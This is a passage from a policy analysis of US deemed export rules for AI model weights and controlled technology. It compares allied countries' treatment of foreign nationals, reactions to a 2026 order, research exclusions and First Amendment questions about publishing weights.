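Nationals of the listed countries would have to be 27 times as likely to steal as other people before excluding them worked as well as cutting the group to 50. The true value of *r* is unknown, and it could differ greatly between countries and between people. The best argument for a nationality limit is that it could still reduce the risk after the lab has restricted access, as the last column shows, but the gain is much smaller by then. At *r* = 10, excluding the 20 prevents 53 percent of thefts if the lab does nothing else, but only a further 12 percentage points if the lab has already cut the group to 50.

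The calculation assumes that people who lose access cannot steal the weights another way, and that a foreign government will not then focus on the 50 who remain. It also leaves out hackers, who can take over an employee's account and use whatever access that employee has. Having fewer powerful accounts therefore helps against hackers too, but the account holders' nationality makes no difference.

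General limits can slow research, and they protect files better than knowledge. A researcher can remember a training method, and a recorder in a meeting room can pick up a discussion of it regardless of the controls on the weights.

Companies may also choose weaker security than the country needs, because they pay for it, while others bear part of the harm from a theft. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. A deemed export rule at least binds every company that holds the listed technology, whereas a lab can abandon a voluntary access limit that slows a release.

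Someone must still be able to handle the weights, and any of the 50 people with access could steal them. But a lab could thoroughly vet everyone in a group that small, including the US citizens and green-card holders whom the deemed export rule doesn't cover.

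## How do allied countries treat the same access?

Most US allies do not treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside their own borders as an export. A company in London, Munich or Toronto can usually show such technology to a Chinese employee without an export permit. Japan requires a permit if the employee is under strong foreign influence, whatever their nationality. Australia's approach is closer to the US rule. Since March 2025, it has enforced a criminal offence for releasing controlled technology to many foreign nationals.

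To compare the systems, suppose a Chinese citizen with a new doctorate has a permanent, full-time job at a commercial AI lab in the country concerned. The graduate lives there on a temporary work visa, has no other citizenship or permanent residency, and receives no money or instructions from China. On its premises, the lab shows the graduate an unpublished file about making advanced chips. The file is on that country's control list, and nobody suspects a military use. A US lab would need a licence if the file's ECCN required one for China and no exclusion applied.

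Chip technology is a better basis for comparison than model weights because several allies control it too. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024) lists eight countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, with controls similar to those BIS introduced in September 2024 on chips, quantum computers and other new technologies.

### The United Kingdom

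British export controls depend mainly on where technology is going and how it will be used. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that the recipient's nationality does not affect whether controls apply, and that the UK has no deemed exports. The graduate can therefore read the file in London without a licence. The lab would need a licence to email the file to Beijing, and the graduate would need one to take it there on a laptop.

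The main exception concerns weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Under Articles 10 and 11 of the Export Control Order 2008, transferring WMD-related technology requires permission even within the country. The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* explains that the duty begins when someone knows, suspects or has been told by the government that the technology may help a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, or missiles to deliver such weapons. The duty applies even if the technology is on no control list or the recipient is British. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

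Britain requires many foreign students and researchers to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they work in certain sensitive fields. The UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore but not China or India. It also exempts anyone with indefinite leave to remain, the British counterpart of a green card. A dual national generally needs only one exempt citizenship, whereas the US arms-export rules count every citizenship a person has ever held.

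ATAS applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor students, which are mostly universities. The graduate at the commercial lab needs no certificate. If a university hired the same graduate for the same work, the graduate might need a certificate before applying for a Skilled Worker visa, and would wait at least 30 working days for it. They would need another if their job title or the scope of the research changed. A graduate with a Global Talent visa could take the university job without a certificate.

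The scheme therefore leaves out most companies, although a company may hold more valuable technology than a nearby university. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026), the MP who opened it complained that the scheme had "quite low salience", even in the Foreign Office.

### The European Union

EU rules depend on where a person lives. Article 2 of the *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) covers technical assistance to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" in the EU. Technical assistance includes instruction, training and passing on working knowledge.

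Even then, the lab does not always need a permit. Lauriane Héau, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains in *The EU Research Security Initiative* (2025) that the control applies where there is a potential WMD use, or a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 8 applies only if the lab knows about that use or the authorities have told the lab about it.

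The graduate probably meets neither condition for this control. Someone with a permanent job and a home in Munich is hard to describe as a resident of China who is temporarily present in Germany, and nobody suspects a weapons or military use. A scholar from Shanghai who visits for three months would meet the residence condition, but the lab would need authorisation only if it knew of such a use or the authorities had told it of one.

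*List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, from the European Studies Unit at the University of Liège, covers six cases. All assume that the lab already knows of a weapons or military use. In those circumstances, a lab needs authorisation to train a visiting non-EU researcher to work on listed items. If the visitor's own project involves no listed items but others in the lab work on them, the lab in principle needs no authorisation but has to keep the projects apart. Authorisation is also necessary if the visitor gives technical help to their home laboratory by video call.

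The regulation's definition depends on residence, although the unit describes these visitors as non-EU citizens. The definition may therefore cover a German who lives in Shanghai and returns for a month's research, but may exclude a Chinese citizen who has settled in Munich.

Member states decide how to apply these controls and can extend them to items that are not on the EU list. Germany's foreign trade ordinance, the *Aussenwirtschaftsverordnung (AWV)* (2024), adds national rules on technical assistance connected with weapons and military uses. A German lab should check how the ordinance treats someone with a time-limited right to stay, because living in Germany may not determine that person's status under national law. Universities have to make the same checks as companies. The German licensing agency, BAFA, reminds researchers in *Export Control in Science & Research* that export rules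 apply to them even though the constitution protects scientific freedom.

As of January 2025, according to Héau, the Dutch education ministry was preparing a Knowledge Security Screening Act, which would require checks on foreign researchers and students entering particularly sensitive fields. It was not yet known which fields the act would cover. Dutch institutions already had national guidelines and a government contact point for advice, and were expected to assess their own risks. Such screening resembles ATAS more than a deemed export licence, because it approves a person for a field of research rather than the release of a particular technology.

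Since 2012, France has protected sensitive research by having it take place in restricted zones. An AI lab could adapt that approach fairly easily, since it already needs to control who can access the rooms and systems that hold its model weights.

### Japan

Japan used to rely on residence alone to decide who could receive controlled technology without a licence. Under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, an organisation in Japan needs a licence to give such technology to a non-resident, even inside the country. But foreigners can count as residents if they work at an office in Japan or have stayed for six months, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The graduate could therefore become a resident on starting the job, and the lab could then share controlled files with them as freely as with Japanese staff.

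In 2022 the government extended the licence requirement to residents under the significant influence of a non-resident. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021), a handout from the trade ministry for new university and research staff, sets out three categories:

- people under the control of a foreign government, company or university by contract, such as a professor who also has a job at a foreign university;
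- people whom a foreign government substantially controls through money, such as a student on its scholarship or a researcher who receives large personal grants through its recruitment programme;
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The graduate fits none of these categories, so the lab needs no licence. It would need one if the graduate were still receiving a Chinese government scholarship. It would also need one for a Japanese colleague with a second job at a Chinese university. The US rule would never apply to an American with the same second job.

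Employers ask everyone who may see controlled technology, including Japanese citizens, to sign a statement about these ties. METI stresses that someone in one of the categories is not necessarily a security concern. The employer has to apply for a licence before sharing the technology with that person, and the ministry may refuse.

The test still leaves gaps. A foreign company's subsidiary in Japan does not count as a foreign company, so a job at the Tokyo office of a Beijing firm would not by itself put someone in the first category. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing instead looks at the ultimate parent company. Japan's system also depends on honest answers. Linwei Ding worked with Chinese AI companies while he was at Google, which is the kind of tie the first category is meant to cover, but he hid it from his employer.

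### Australia

Australia adopted something close to the US rule in 2024, when it added section 10A to its Defence Trade Controls Act. The section makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply listed technology to certain foreign persons inside Australia without a permit. The offence covers skills and training as well as documents. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) gives the example of a doctoral supervisor who hands a foreign student controlled blueprints for a hypersonic vehicle.

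The section exempts people from countries on Australia's Foreign Country List and anyone with a recognised security clearance from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or New Zealand. China is not on the list, so the lab needs a permit for the graduate. It would no longer need one if the graduate became a permanent resident, because the Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* counts permanent residents as Australian persons.

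Australia's system is simpler than the American one, because an employer can use the same list of exempt countries for almost everything instead of checking each item against the employee's country. As a result, Australia can require a permit for a release to someone from an unlisted country even if the United States would not require a licence to send the same item there.

The change came into force on 1 September 2024, but the government gave employers six months to prepare. The University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls* dates the offence from 1 March 2025. Before then, supplying the technology without a permit was an offence only if the recipient was outside Australia.

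### Canada, South Korea and China

Canada's Export and Import Permits Act controls technology when someone discloses it from a place in Canada to a place outside the country, so the lab in Toronto needs no export permit for the graduate. Canada's separate Controlled Goods Program vets people who handle military and missile-related goods, but most commercial chip and AI work falls outside it.

South Korea's rules are stricter. Its Foreign Trade Act covers transfers of listed strategic technology from a Korean national or company to a foreigner, whether in South Korea or abroad. Under that wording, a lab in Seoul would need a permit to give the graduate access unless an exemption applied.

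China, which is not an ally, has a similar provision. Article 2 of its Export Control Law of 2020 covers Chinese citizens and organisations providing controlled items, including technology, to foreign organisations and individuals, even if the items stay in China. The graduate is not a foreigner there, but a Beijing lab would apparently need a licence to show the same file to an American employee. It is less clear how the authorities treat everyday conversations between colleagues, which the article does not explain.

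| Country | Does the lab need a permit for the graduate? | Main provision | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the ECCN requires a licence for China and no exclusion applies | EAR § 734.13 | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| United Kingdom | No | Export Control Order 2008, Articles 10 and 11 | WMD use (nationality matters only for ATAS) |
| Germany | Probably not | Regulation 2021/821, Article 8, and the foreign trade ordinance | Residence and end use |
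| Netherlands | Probably not | Regulation 2021/821, Article 8 | Residence and end use |
| Japan | No | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Residence and foreign influence |
| Australia | Yes | Defence Trade Controls Act, section 10A | Nationality, permanent residency and security clearance |
| Canada | No | Export and Import Permits Act | Whether the technology leaves Canada |
| South Korea | Probably yes | Foreign Trade Act | Nationality |
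| China, for an American employee | Probably yes | Export Control Law, Article 2 | Nationality |

The pattern would change if the graduate had permanent residency in the country where they work, but the lab learned that they were passing its methods to a missile programme. The British lab would then need permission to show them the file. The US deemed export rule would not apply to a green-card holder, although other US controls on weapons-related activity could.

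### When US rules follow the technology abroad

The British lab can ignore nationality only while the technology is outside US jurisdiction. If the file came from a US supplier and is still subject to the EAR, showing it to the graduate may be a deemed reexport to China. PraxisAuril, a British association for people who commercialise university research, warns that contracts for US technology often contain reexport clauses, which can stop a university from sharing the technology with foreign nationals inside the United Kingdom.

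A British lab that follows the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may have to treat staff differently by nationality, which British law generally forbids. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so an employer who takes a Chinese engineer off a project because of their nationality risks a discrimination claim. The act allows nationality distinctions that British legislation requires, but this exception doesn't cover the EAR. An employer might argue that it acted to protect national security, but it would have to show that its action was proportionate.

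Privacy law also complicates compliance with the EAR. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an employer process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A German lab that asks about citizenship to comply with the EAR therefore needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in keeping its access to US technology. It should also collect no more than it needs, so a demand for every past citizenship would be hard to defend where only the most recent one matters under the EAR.

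The same issue can affect customers. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June 2026 order to state that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply.

Section 734.20 of the EAR exempts allied employers from some licence requirements. If the London lab may lawfully hold the US file, it can show the file to the graduate, as a permanent employee, without a separate licence once it has taken precautions such as screening for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries.

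The lab could ask everyone who will see the file, including British staff, the same questions about their contacts. It would then have much less need to sort people by nationality, and it might find a British employee with a paid position in China, whom the EAR's deemed reexport rule would not cover.

Asking everyone the same questions can still produce unequal results. Regular travel to China can count as a substantive contact, and a Chinese graduate is more likely than a British colleague to visit parents there. British law also restricts neutral rules that put one nationality at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. A lab's screening would be easier to justify if it considered what each trip involved instead of rejecting everyone who travels to China.

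The provision also does not cover people who are not permanent and regular employees, such as most visiting fellows, interns and doctoral students. For them, the lab may still have to rely on nationality or apply to BIS. A supplier's contract can be stricter than the EAR. If it bars all access by Chinese nationals, § 734.20 does not release the lab from that term.

BIS's September 2024 controls also raise a privacy question. Orrick reports that BIS largely exempted deemed reexports, so a French quantum company could hire a Brazilian without considering the controls. To hire a Chinese national, the company would have to rely on BIS's general licence for quantum work, and might then have to send personal details about its staff to a US agency every year.

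### What AUKUS changes

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has removed many permit requirements for trade among its members. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024) describes three national exemptions that together cover most military goods and technology, including re-exports and transfers within a member country. Australia's exemption also covers most dual-use items. Exporters in Australia must still notify the government before each transfer, according to the University of Queensland.

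AUKUS can help a British company obtain US technology lawfully, which is the first condition of § 734.20. It helps much less with sharing that technology with the company's Chinese staff. Even if an exemption covers sending a file from California to London, a Chinese employee's citizenship still matters, so the company has to consider who will see the file after it arrives.

AUKUS evidently did not require its three members to apply the same rules to foreign nationals, even for technology they agreed to share. Australia passed its AUKUS exemption and section 10A in the same act, which looks like a bargain of fewer permits between allies for closer control of foreign nationals at home. But the United Kingdom joined the same arrangement without adopting a general deemed export rule.

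### How allies reacted to the June 2026 order

Section 734.20 protects only firms that may lawfully hold the technology, so it did not protect allied employers under the June order against Anthropic. Unlike the 2025 control on model weights, the order also gave allies no special treatment, so a British or Japanese user of Fable 5 was treated the same as a Chinese one.

The European Commission objected to this treatment two days after the order. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making it normal to cut off foreign users.

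Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that the British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The quotation comes from one unnamed person, but the German broadcaster DW also reported that the United States had rejected the request.

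The dispute continued at the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US government's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He wanted the democracies' security agencies to work together and promised more money for French AI in case they did not, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

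Delegates also discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban. According to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026), several delegations had raised the idea, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the partners could be countries or companies. If the United Kingdom were a trusted partner but access depended on citizenship, a Chinese engineer in London would remain shut out, whereas an exemption for a British company could cover everyone it employed.

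In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, before any ally had publicly received trusted-partner status.

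These reactions were mostly about losing a service, and the politicians said little about foreign engineers at US labs. In the longer run, the order may strengthen the case for AI that the US government cannot switch off. But promises made during a crisis are weak evidence that governments will pay for such AI, and several governments already wanted to depend less on US technology before June.

### Do people and projects move to the laxer country?

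A researcher who cannot see a controlled file at a US lab may face fewer restrictions in London, so a company with offices in both countries has some reason to place a Chinese specialist there. If the company develops new technology in London without controlled US material, the deemed export rules may not apply at all.

The advantage is limited because US rules can cover work done abroad. The 2025 control on model weights would have applied to some weights that foreign companies trained with chips subject to the EAR. Researchers also choose jobs for pay, computing power and colleagues, and a permit rule may matter less than any of these. None of the evidence from the June order or the allied systems measures how many people moved because of an export rule.

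Researchers could test whether Australia's section 10A offence has changed where people work. They could compare hiring from countries on and off the exempt list before and after March 2025, in fields with much controlled technology and in fields with little. A fall only among nationals of unlisted countries in the controlled fields would be good evidence of an effect, though the study would still have to separate it from the effects of changes in visas and research funding.

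Differences inside one country may have a more immediate effect. A Chinese graduate who faces a long ATAS check for a university post in Britain can take a similar job at a company without one, even though the company may have more sensitive technology. Héau describes a different risk in the EU, where research institutes may refuse foreign partnerships because the rules are unclear, which can discourage harmless work.

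### What a common allied rule would need

To adopt a common rule on foreign nationals' access, the allies would first need to control the same technology. They made some progress in 2024, and BIS responded with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items. Orrick describes the exception as permission to supply the newly controlled items, so it mainly determines which countries can receive them. A common rule would also have to specify which people in those countries can access them.

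Governments could extend the same principle to employees. BIS could agree that a release to someone who had passed an ally's approved vetting system was not a deemed reexport. A security clearance from the employer's government already counts as one of the safeguards under section 734.20, and Australia recognises clearances from four other countries. But clearances are slow to obtain and intended for government secrets, so commercial labs would need a lighter form of vetting.

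A list of trusted nationalities would be easier to agree on. It would help a Canadian in London but not the Chinese graduate, and it would not catch a Canadian secretly working for a foreign government. Employers would still face the equality problem unless each country changed its law to permit distinctions by nationality.

Japan's influence test seems a better starting point, because an employer can apply it to everyone and it focuses on the ties that make someone a risk. At a minimum, someone needs to check the answers for the most sensitive jobs, and the questions need to cover threats to relatives as well as contracts and money. People who fail should be able to appeal, as applicants can when the British government refuses an ATAS certificate.

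Each ally would also have to write the vetting duty into its own law, so that employers had a domestic legal basis for collecting personal data or restricting someone's access. This would be difficult in the EU, where member states already apply the controls on technical assistance differently. By January 2025, an EU working party had begun to prepare guidance on transfers of know-how, but guidance alone would not legally require employers to vet people.

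The United States would also have to accept the common vetting at home. Otherwise a Chinese engineer who passed it in London could move to the same company's San Francisco office and need a licence to read the same file. For model weights, the allies would first have to agree on what to control, since BIS removed its own entry for them in November 2026.

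## How do the rules fit with open and academic research?

The deemed export rule does not affect most academic research. The EAR do not cover published information or the results of research that the researchers intend to publish, so a Chinese doctoral student at a US university can do most AI research without a licence. Universities have much less protection when a company gives them something confidential, such as closed model weights, because planning to publish the results does not exempt the material that the company supplied.

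The export rules don't cover published information. If BIS listed closed weights again, a lab might need a licence to give them to one carefully vetted engineer from China, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

### Published information

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in its August 2026 text, excludes from the rules unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes books in public libraries, talks at open conferences and files on public websites. Paid material also qualifies if anyone can buy access.

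The EAR treat a paper, dataset or algorithm as already published if its author sends it to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers and intends it to become public if accepted. A professor in Boston can therefore send such a draft to a co-author in Shanghai without a licence.

BIS has made two exceptions. It still controls published encryption software unless the source code meets separate conditions. It also still controls certain files for making guns after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a similar machine. The exception for gun files matters for AI because it shows that BIS can keep controlling a file that anyone can download.

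### Fundamental research

Universities rely most on the exclusion in § 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition does not mention universities, so a company's research team can qualify if it is free to publish. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

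The exclusion covers only the results of the research. The usual rules still apply to any controlled technology a researcher needs to do the work. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, warns that the exclusion also does not cover controlled equipment or research outside the United States.

Research can still qualify for the fundamental research exclusion if a sponsor has the right to review papers before publication. The sponsor may check a draft for confidential information it supplied, or briefly delay the paper while it files a patent. If the sponsor can block publication for any other reason, the researchers are not free to publish, and the results are subject to the EAR until the restriction expires or the sponsor gives it up.

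LBNL, the Energy Department's laboratory in Berkeley, tells its staff that a project loses the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. The regulation is less strict about government-funded work. Its examples of national security controls include restrictions on the participation of non-citizens, and the results still qualify if the researchers have met all such controls and are free to publish. A university that follows LBNL's rule may therefore treat a government-funded project as controlled for longer than it needs to.

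Losing the exclusion does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence, since many results, such as ordinary training code, are probably EAR99.

### The directive behind the exclusion

The idea comes from NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in September 1985, during the dispute over university supercomputers. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to classify the information. Each agency has to decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant, so researchers don't learn halfway through a project that they cannot publish their work.

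The directive relies on a 1982 National Research Council panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of US technology, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. The directive also warns that a more significant problem might develop as government, universities and industry work together more closely. AI research now fits that description well, since many academics depend on companies for models and computing power.

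NSDD-189 is a weaker guarantee than universities sometimes suggest. It covers only federally funded research, and it allows restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article written soon after the directive, pointed to a loophole that allowed the administration to keep imposing controls. ECRA is a statute, so the directive would not prevent BIS from using its powers under it. In a later memorandum, reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, the Defense Department told its own agencies to respect the policy in contracted research, but the memorandum does not bind BIS.

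Classification, the directive's preferred tool, also works badly for frontier AI because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and private companies pay for most frontier research. The protection for that work comes from § 734.8, which BIS can amend.

### One research group, three projects

Suppose a professor at a US university works with two doctoral students, one a Chinese citizen and the other an Iranian citizen. Both hold student visas and have no other nationality or residency. Suppose also that BIS has relisted closed weights on the terms of the 2025 entry, but without its exclusion for permanent employees. That exclusion might not have helped the students anyway, because doctoral students often work part-time on short appointments.

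The group first downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to study how it represents facts. The weights are published, so both students can copy them, inspect them and take them home. The group then trains the model further and plans to release the new version with its paper. The new weights are a result of fundamental research, so the students can share them freely even before the paper appears.

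Next, a company lends the group the weights of its best closed model under a confidentiality agreement. Giving the weights to a US university is not an export, but letting the students copy them is probably a release to China and to Iran, and the university would need a licence for each. The group's plan to publish its findings doesn't change this, because the weights are an input to the research. A licence exception allows US universities to release many kinds of technology to their full-time foreign employees, but not to nationals of countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China and Iran.

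The company could instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the students send in experiments. This would probably not count as a release to the students unless their work required them to see parts of the weights. The agreement should also limit the company's review of the paper to checking for its own confidential information. If the company can veto the paper, the findings come under the EAR as well, though test scores and charts would rarely need a licence.

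In the last project, the group trains its own model on a cluster that the whole university shares. Running the jobs is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how to make the chips. But the university has to stop the students from opening controlled files that other departments keep on the same disks.

If the group plans to publish its model's weights, the weights are outside the EAR, however much computation was used to train the model. If the university decides to keep the weights private, perhaps to start a company, they come under the EAR from that moment. Even then, the training is unlikely to have reached the 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed would take about four years to reach it, and few universities could give one group that much time.

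A small private model could still reach the threshold, because the 2025 entry could also count the operations used to train a closed model that generated unpublished training data for it. Suppose a research group borrows a company's closed weights under a confidentiality agreement and uses them to write a fifth of its training data. If the company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model, the group's model would be over the threshold even if the group's own training took a thousandth as many. If the agreement also stops the group from publishing, the student who trained the group's model might need a licence to keep a copy.

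| What the students receive | Licence from the control list now? | Licence if BIS listed closed weights again? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, or the group's own version before release | No | No |
| The company's closed weights | Probably not, because they are probably EAR99 | Yes, for each student |
| Answers and scores from the company's servers | No | Probably not |
| The group's own weights, which it will publish | No | No |
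| The group's own weights, kept private | Probably not | No, if below the threshold |
| The same, trained largely on the closed model's unpublished text | Probably not | Probably, unless the best open model is strong enough to exempt them |

The table covers only the control list. The university must also follow the separate US sanctions on Iran, and an end-user control could apply if either student still worked for an organisation on the Entity List.

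### Why publication removes a model from control

Weights posted on a public website count as published under § 734.7, so the EAR no longer apply to them. The reasoning is that information anyone can get is no longer secret. BIS accepted this for AI models in 2025, when it exempted published weights from its new entry. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so the threshold rose as open models improved.

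Some models that developers call open would not qualify. If a company approves each download or forbids users from sharing the file, it has restricted further dissemination. A licence that only bans certain uses, such as designing weapons, seems compatible with the text. The section also does not specify who must publish the file, so it is unclear how BIS would treat stolen weights posted online.

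When closed weights are controlled, the exclusion for published models gives developers a reason to publish. A company with dozens of foreign researchers could release a model instead of applying for dozens of licences. This incentive is weak for a leading model, because the company would be giving away its main product. It could matter more for an older model that no longer earns much, or for a university that has no staff to handle licences. The exclusion also gives academics another reason to work on open models, which may leave them knowing less about the closed models that most people use.

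The government has also left open models out of newer measures. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary review of new frontier models does not cover US companies' open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press attributes the lenient treatment of open models to an industry campaign against possible controls on Chinese ones. It agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

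### Controlling open models at other points

BIS could treat powerful weights like the gun files and keep controlling them after publication. It would then have to decide what a developer must do before posting them. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would do little about misuse inside the United States and would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Those checks would have to work perfectly, because one permitted user could upload the file again elsewhere. The article recommends judging each model separately.

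Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who helped write the proposal for vetting AI labs' staff, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. This makes sense because a government can still act on things that are harder to copy than a file. Running a large model for many users takes chips, and a developer must train a model before releasing it.

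Anthropic has proposed controls of this kind, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) summarises as tighter limits on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The firm finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from some limits on open ones, which is a reason to scrutinise its proposals. However, testing a model before release would catch dangers that no control could undo afterwards.

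None of these measures depends on the nationality of the people who built the model. Chip controls apply to the user's hardware, and safety tests apply to the model. Once a developer decides to publish the weights, the deemed export rule hardly applies except in the weeks before release, when the weights are still secret.

A US control on publication would also not cover models from other countries. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling the products around them. Another Just Security article predicts that if US developers stopped releasing models, many universities and governments that cannot afford to train their own would turn to Chinese ones. This seems likely for ordinary uses, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a US model much more dangerous than any available Chinese one.

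In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the government would need to repeat the assessment before relying on the 2024 advice.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to require people to get permission before they publish. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and usually presume that it is unconstitutional. Two encryption cases from the 1990s tested how far this presumption applies to export licences.

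Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The Commerce Department had taken over the controls by the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May 1999 a panel of the court ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, the process had no firm final deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

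That ruling has no force as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code in January 2000, before the rehearing. A district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules in the way Bernstein feared.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. A district court upheld the export rules in 1998 because it considered code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers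 use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and the restriction is suitably narrow. BIS had changed its rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful.

*Junger* therefore remains good law in the Sixth Circuit, while *Bernstein* is useful mostly for its reasoning. Neither case was about weights, and comparing weights to source code is doubtful. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have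 upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

A different essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of expressive activity, which gives them a claim to count as pure speech. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. The argument has some force for a model's answers, which people read, but it is less convincing for the weights, since training on speech does not necessarily make them speech. Researchers do publish weights for others to study, which resembles the exchange of ideas in *Junger*, but under that case the government could still regulate what the weights do.

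A research paper about a training method has much stronger protection than a model's weights. People write papers to explain ideas, and requiring a licence to publish one would be a prior restraint in the ordinary sense. This is awkward for security, because a method may be as useful to a rival lab as the weights of one model.

### Building safeguards into a licence

Ben Vagle (2026) accepts in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that Congress or an agency should build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

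The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. Later cases added that officials need clear standards. For model weights, this could mean giving BIS 30 days to show a judge that a particular release would be dangerous, rather than requiring the developer to prove it safe.

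The safeguards are a sensible precaution for the government. Without them, the whole scheme could be struck down with nothing to replace it if courts decide that weights are speech. If courts decide otherwise, the safeguards will have slowed the process somewhat. Even with safeguards, a court that applied strict scrutiny could find the restriction too broad. A deadline of a few weeks might also be too short to test a new model properly, unless the developer gave officials access well before release.

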